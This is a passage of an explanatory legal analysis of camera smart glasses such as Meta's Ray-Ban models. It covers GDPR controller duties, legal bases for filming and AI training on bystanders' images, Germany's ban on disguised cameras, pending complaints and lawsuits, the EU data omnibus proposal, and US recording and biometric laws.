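In the second row, if the wearer is exempt and the provider is not a controller, the bystander has nobody to complain to under the GDPR. Local processing benefits bystanders because the company has no copy of the picture, but it may also mean that nobody has a duty to them under data protection law. The EDPB points out that criminal, civil and labour law may still apply to the wearer.

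Processing on sealed cloud servers probably does not have the same legal effect as local processing, because the company still runs the servers and decides what they do. Its staff being unable to read the pictures would help show that the processing is proportionate, but the company could still be responsible for it.

### Why a legal basis is hard to find

When the GDPR applies, a controller needs one of the legal bases listed in the regulation. For filming strangers, the two realistic options are consent and legitimate interest.

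Consent has to come before the processing. According to PPC Land, Hamburg's authority cites a 2025 Court of Justice ruling about body cameras used by a Swedish transport company's staff. The ruling requires anyone who films people to tell them the basics, including who is filming and why, at the time of filming. A faint light on a frame does not give people that information. To get valid consent, a wearer would have to announce the recording or wear a visible sign, and also explain that the picture might go to Meta. This is possible at a dinner table but impractical on a station platform.

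Companies find this even harder, since they have no contact with the person filmed. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the Board's view that privacy notices "do not seem sufficient or appropriate to inform non-users". The Board also rejects consent given after the recording, so a wearer who films a stranger and then asks permission has not obtained consent in the legal sense.

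Legitimate interest does not require anyone's agreement, but the controller must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people affected must not outweigh it. Reading a sign is a genuine interest, and uploading one picture may be necessary if the phone cannot read the sign itself. As local models improve, it will be harder to argue that uploading the picture was necessary.

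Hamburg's data protection authority expects the balance of interests to favour the bystander in most everyday situations, because glasses can record covertly. *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* (Krempl, 2026) reports the authority's conclusion that everyday use in public has hardly any legal basis unless Meta improves the design and default settings. The authority makes an exception for some visually impaired wearers, partly because others can often recognise them by a cane, guide dog or armband. Blind wearers without any of these would have a weaker case, which is hard to justify.

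The Board does not rule out legitimate interest as a legal basis. But because bystanders know so little about the processing, it considers a legitimate interest "particularly difficult to demonstrate" when a company uses the picture for AI training or other commercial purposes beyond the service the wearer requested. That leaves room for an assistant that answers the wearer's question and then deletes the picture. It also means that a company could improve its legal position by warning bystanders better, although the Board did not say how much better the warnings would have to be.

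Face recognition would be subject to stricter rules whether it ran on the device or in the cloud. The GDPR generally prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone unless a narrow exception applies, and Hamburg's data protection authority believes both Meta and the wearer would have to meet this standard if face recognition were switched on.

### When the wearer allows AI training

By default, Meta trains its AI on Europeans' conversations with the assistant. The Hamburg authority argues that a wearer who leaves this setting on loses the household exemption altogether, because the data leaves the private sphere and serves a company's separate purpose. The wearer and Meta then become joint controllers of the bystanders' data used in training, and each needs a legal basis. The authority found that neither consent nor legitimate interest would normally be enough.

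If the wearer and Meta are jointly responsible, the GDPR lets a bystander exercise their rights against either. Someone who recognised a neighbour's glasses could ask the neighbour, rather than Meta, what had happened to their picture, though most neighbours would not know. It also seems harsh to hold wearers responsible for a default that Meta chose, and regulators are unlikely to pursue many of them. The argument for joint responsibility is more useful as a way to put pressure on Meta, because it exposes Meta's customers to legal risk.

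In Hamburg's analysis, the exemption ends when the company uses the data for its own purposes. The place of processing matters because it determines whether the company can do that. An assistant that ran entirely on the phone would avoid the problem, provided the app sent nothing back for training, and so would a cloud assistant with training switched off.

The authority also had to explain why its conclusion differed from a May 2025 ruling in which the Cologne Higher Regional Court allowed Meta to rely on legitimate interest to train its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* records that Hamburg's authority, in agreement with the other German regulators, then decided against starting provisional proceedings to prohibit that training. In 2026 it argued that those users had accounts, had chosen to publish the posts and could object beforehand,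 none of which is true of a person who walks past someone wearing the glasses.

This distinction is persuasive, and one can accept it without opposing AI training in general. The Board had already answered broader questions from the Irish regulator about when a model counts as anonymous and how a company can justify training on the basis of legitimate interest (EDPB, 2024). This justification is harder to make for bystanders than for most people, because they do not expect their data to be collected.

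### Processing without recording

Bitkom distinguishes between processing camera images and recording them, and its guide includes a section on how the law classifies the difference. Whether the distinction helps a company depends on the wording of each law.

The GDPR still applies to a company that deletes images immediately. The regulation covers collecting and using personal data as well as storing it, so glasses that analyse a face for half a second and then delete the image have processed personal data. Because a picture that exists for half a second intrudes less than one kept for a year, the company has a better argument under legitimate interest. It still has to show that this basis applies.

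Other laws depend more on what counts as recording. If a law prohibits recording private speech, a wake-word detector that overwrites everything it does not recognise is much easier to defend than an app that saves the conversation. Even then, deleting the sound is not enough if software has already transcribed it. The test should be whether any information about the person survives in any form, and a company that keeps summaries would fail it.

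### Germany's ban on disguised cameras

Section 8 of the TDDDG, the German law on data protection in telecommunications and digital services, prohibits selling or possessing transmitting devices that look like everyday objects and are particularly suited and intended for listening to people or taking their picture unnoticed. Because the ban applies to the device rather than the data, camera glasses that never uploaded an image could still be illegal if they served as a hidden camera.

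The Federal Network Agency, which enforces the ban, declined to prohibit the glasses, as Hardwareluxx's *Smart Glasses: Bundesnetzagentur lehnt Verbot ab* (2026) reported. The agency had judged the recording light noticeable from up to five metres. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, disagrees and wants a sales ban on the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer. Its *Big Brother is watching* (2026) announced a criminal complaint against the management of Meta, Ray-Ban and Oakley and of four retailers, including Fielmann and MediaMarkt. The complaint asks prosecutors to investigate and does not establish that anyone broke the law.

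Much of the dispute is about whether people notice the filming. The Hamburg commissioner's view that the light is too faint in daylight contradicts the agency's main reason for leaving the glasses on sale. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports HateAid's survey finding that 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid is a party to the dispute, but its figures address whether people understand a light that they can see, which the agency's inspection could not address.

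Bitkom's distinction matters because the light on the second-generation glasses stays off when the wearer asks the assistant a question. If answering that question counts as taking someone's picture, the glasses do so without any signal every time, and the agency's five metres are irrelevant. If it is only processing, the agency's conclusion is easier to defend. Manufacturers can also argue that they never intended covert filming, and point out that the camera shuts off when someone covers the light.

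The agency has reason to be cautious about the wording, because the law also covers possession. A finding against the glasses could make their German owners offenders, including blind people who use them every day.

German politicians may change the law before the courts interpret it. On 20 November 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, discussed a bill against digital violence that was expected to cover smart glasses. Bitkom's *Träger von Smart Glasses nicht unter Generalverdacht stellen* (2026) supports preventing secret recordings but opposes a general ban. Noerr's *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* warns that Germany could again become an outlier in its approach to new technology, as it did with Google Street View.

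That warning looks weaker after events in the Netherlands. On 19 November, after looking at six models, the Dutch regulator recommended that consumers hold off buying camera glasses for everyday use. A week later, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and bar the company from training AI on recordings of people in the country. Soares reports that a ruling is due by 24 December.

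### What buyers are told

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) took a narrower approach. On 24 November 2026 it sued the company behind Ray-Ban because, in its view, buyers did not learn that wearing the glasses in public can breach privacy law. It began separate proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising, though Bergt described the lawsuit against Meta as still planned.

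This lawsuit has an advantage over HateAid's complaint, because a court can decide it without finding that the glasses are illegal. If wearers may be controllers, as Hamburg argues, buyers would want to know that. But the likely remedy is a clearer notice to buyers, which does little for the people being filmed. The notice might even encourage companies to treat legal compliance as the wearer's responsibility, which the Board has said they cannot do.

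### The EU proposal on AI training

EU governments agreed to make it easier to train AI on personal data while regulators were explaining why training on bystanders' data is so hard to justify. The proposal is part of the "data omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 21 October 2026. Its text would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training, so a company would no longer have to justify choosing that basis from scratch each time.

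The Commission had paired this with an unconditional right to object. The Council removed that right and referred instead to the GDPR's existing rule, which requires people to give reasons relating to their situation and sometimes lets a company continue anyway. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that this would reduce people's control over their data and let companies train "without obstacles".

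The right to object is worth less to bystanders than either version of this argument suggests. To use it, they would first have to learn that a stranger's glasses had filmed them and that the picture had reached a company. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid calls this "the first hurdle". The activist Theresia Crone adds that it is very difficult to prove that a company used someone's data for training.

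The change to the legal basis is the greater danger for bystanders. Hamburg's case against Meta depends on the balancing of interests, and a law that names AI training as a legitimate interest would give companies a stronger starting point. A regulator could still find that a passer-by's interests outweigh the company's. The changes are not yet law.

Supporters can reasonably argue that clearer rules would spare companies years of litigation over data people published themselves, as in the Cologne case. That argument supports easing training on public posts but does not extend easily to pictures from glasses. An exception for people who have no relationship with the company would preserve most of the benefit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has acknowledged that the glasses need safeguards but expressed confidence in the existing rules. Belgium,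 France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a coordinated EU position.

### Sound, faces and advertising in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so no American authority begins by identifying the data controller. A bystander has to find a law that covers the particular harm.

Laws on recording conversations are the most widespread, and they cover sound. Federal law allows people to record conversations they take part in. About a dozen states, including California, require the consent of everyone in a private conversation. A wearer who records a talk with a friend without the friend's consent may therefore be acting legally in New York but illegally in California. Recording a conversation at the next table is riskier in both states because the wearer takes no part in it, though a court might decide that people talking loudly in a café could not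 expect privacy.

Silent video of people in public places is mostly legal, apart from voyeurism and similar offences. The law may therefore regulate the video from camera glasses less than the sound, even though the video may upset people more. Local processing makes little difference to the wearer's legal responsibility, because the wearer has already recorded the conversation before any model interprets it. It can affect the provider's responsibility, because the provider would otherwise receive the sound as well.

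Illinois has the strictest law on face scans. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give written notice and get written permission before they scan someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving a financial loss. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under this law over its use of face recognition. If one wearer's glasses scanned the faces of 1,000 Illinois residents in a day without their permission, the company could owe $1 million, even at the lower rate.

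Whether the company would have to pay could depend on where the scans were kept. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court dismissed a claim about the fingerprint and face scans that unlock Apple's devices, because the data stayed on the users' own devices and under their control. A provider of glasses that match faces on the phone would probably cite that decision. A bystander could answer that Apple's customers chose to scan themselves, whereas the provider's software scans passers-by automatically, without their choice. On-device processing therefore gives companies their clearest legal advantage under American law in face recognition, where it protects strangers least, because the phone can still tell the wearer who they are.

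The lawsuit over the Nairobi contractors is instead about misleading advertising. *Bartone v. Meta*, which GDPR Local's *Smart Glasses and GDPR* summarises, began in a federal court in California in March 2026 and appears to be still pending. The complaint depends on Meta receiving the footage, so it would not have arisen from a product that processed everything locally. It also depends on the plaintiffs being customers. The other people in the footage saw no advertisement and bought nothing, so they would struggle to bring the same claim.

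### Existing laws or new ones

Ambrose argues that American policymakers should use the laws they have before writing rules for a single kind of device. A Boston case supports this view, because police and prosecutors were able to arrest and charge a man without a smart glasses law. SmarterArticles reports that witnesses at a public paddling pool in August 2026 accused him of filming children through camera sunglasses. Police seized the glasses, and prosecutors brought 69 further charges over intimate pictures of children. He has pleaded not guilty.

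Rules written for one device also become outdated quickly. Researchers have already put cameras in earbuds, which a law about glasses would not cover, and Bitkom notes that cars, drones and household robots raise the same questions about what a device may capture and keep. The European example also supports this argument, because the Board worked out companies' duties from a regulation written before these glasses existed. Ambrose still wants a comprehensive federal privacy law, and suggests that existing rules for health data could serve as a model for handling smart glasses in medical settings.

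The argument for new rules starts with people who never find out they were filmed, because a law that works only after a complaint gives them little protection, however severe its penalties. The Boston witnesses noticed the man, but most people covertly filmed with glasses don't notice, which is partly why the method is so effective. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that people who discover such videos of themselves online often learn that they have little legal recourse.

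Existing law also sets few rules for how a device must be built. The GDPR requires controllers to design data protection into their processing but only encourages manufacturers to do so. A manufacturer that never receives any pictures may have no duty to make its camera visible. HateAid's petition would fill this gap by allowing sales only if the glasses are clearly identifiable, for instance through coloured markings around the cameras. It also calls for recording limits similar to those for dashcams and body cameras.

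The two positions are closer than the language of bans and panics suggests. Ambrose accepts a law against accessories that defeat the recording light, and Bitkom prefers better product design to prohibition. Lawmakers could require every body-worn camera to signal each use, including pictures taken for an assistant, without singling out glasses. The rule would apply whether a device uploads everything or nothing. The kind of general privacy law Ambrose wants would more likely govern what companies do with data, so it probably wouldn't cover a man who keeps a video of a stranger on his own phone.
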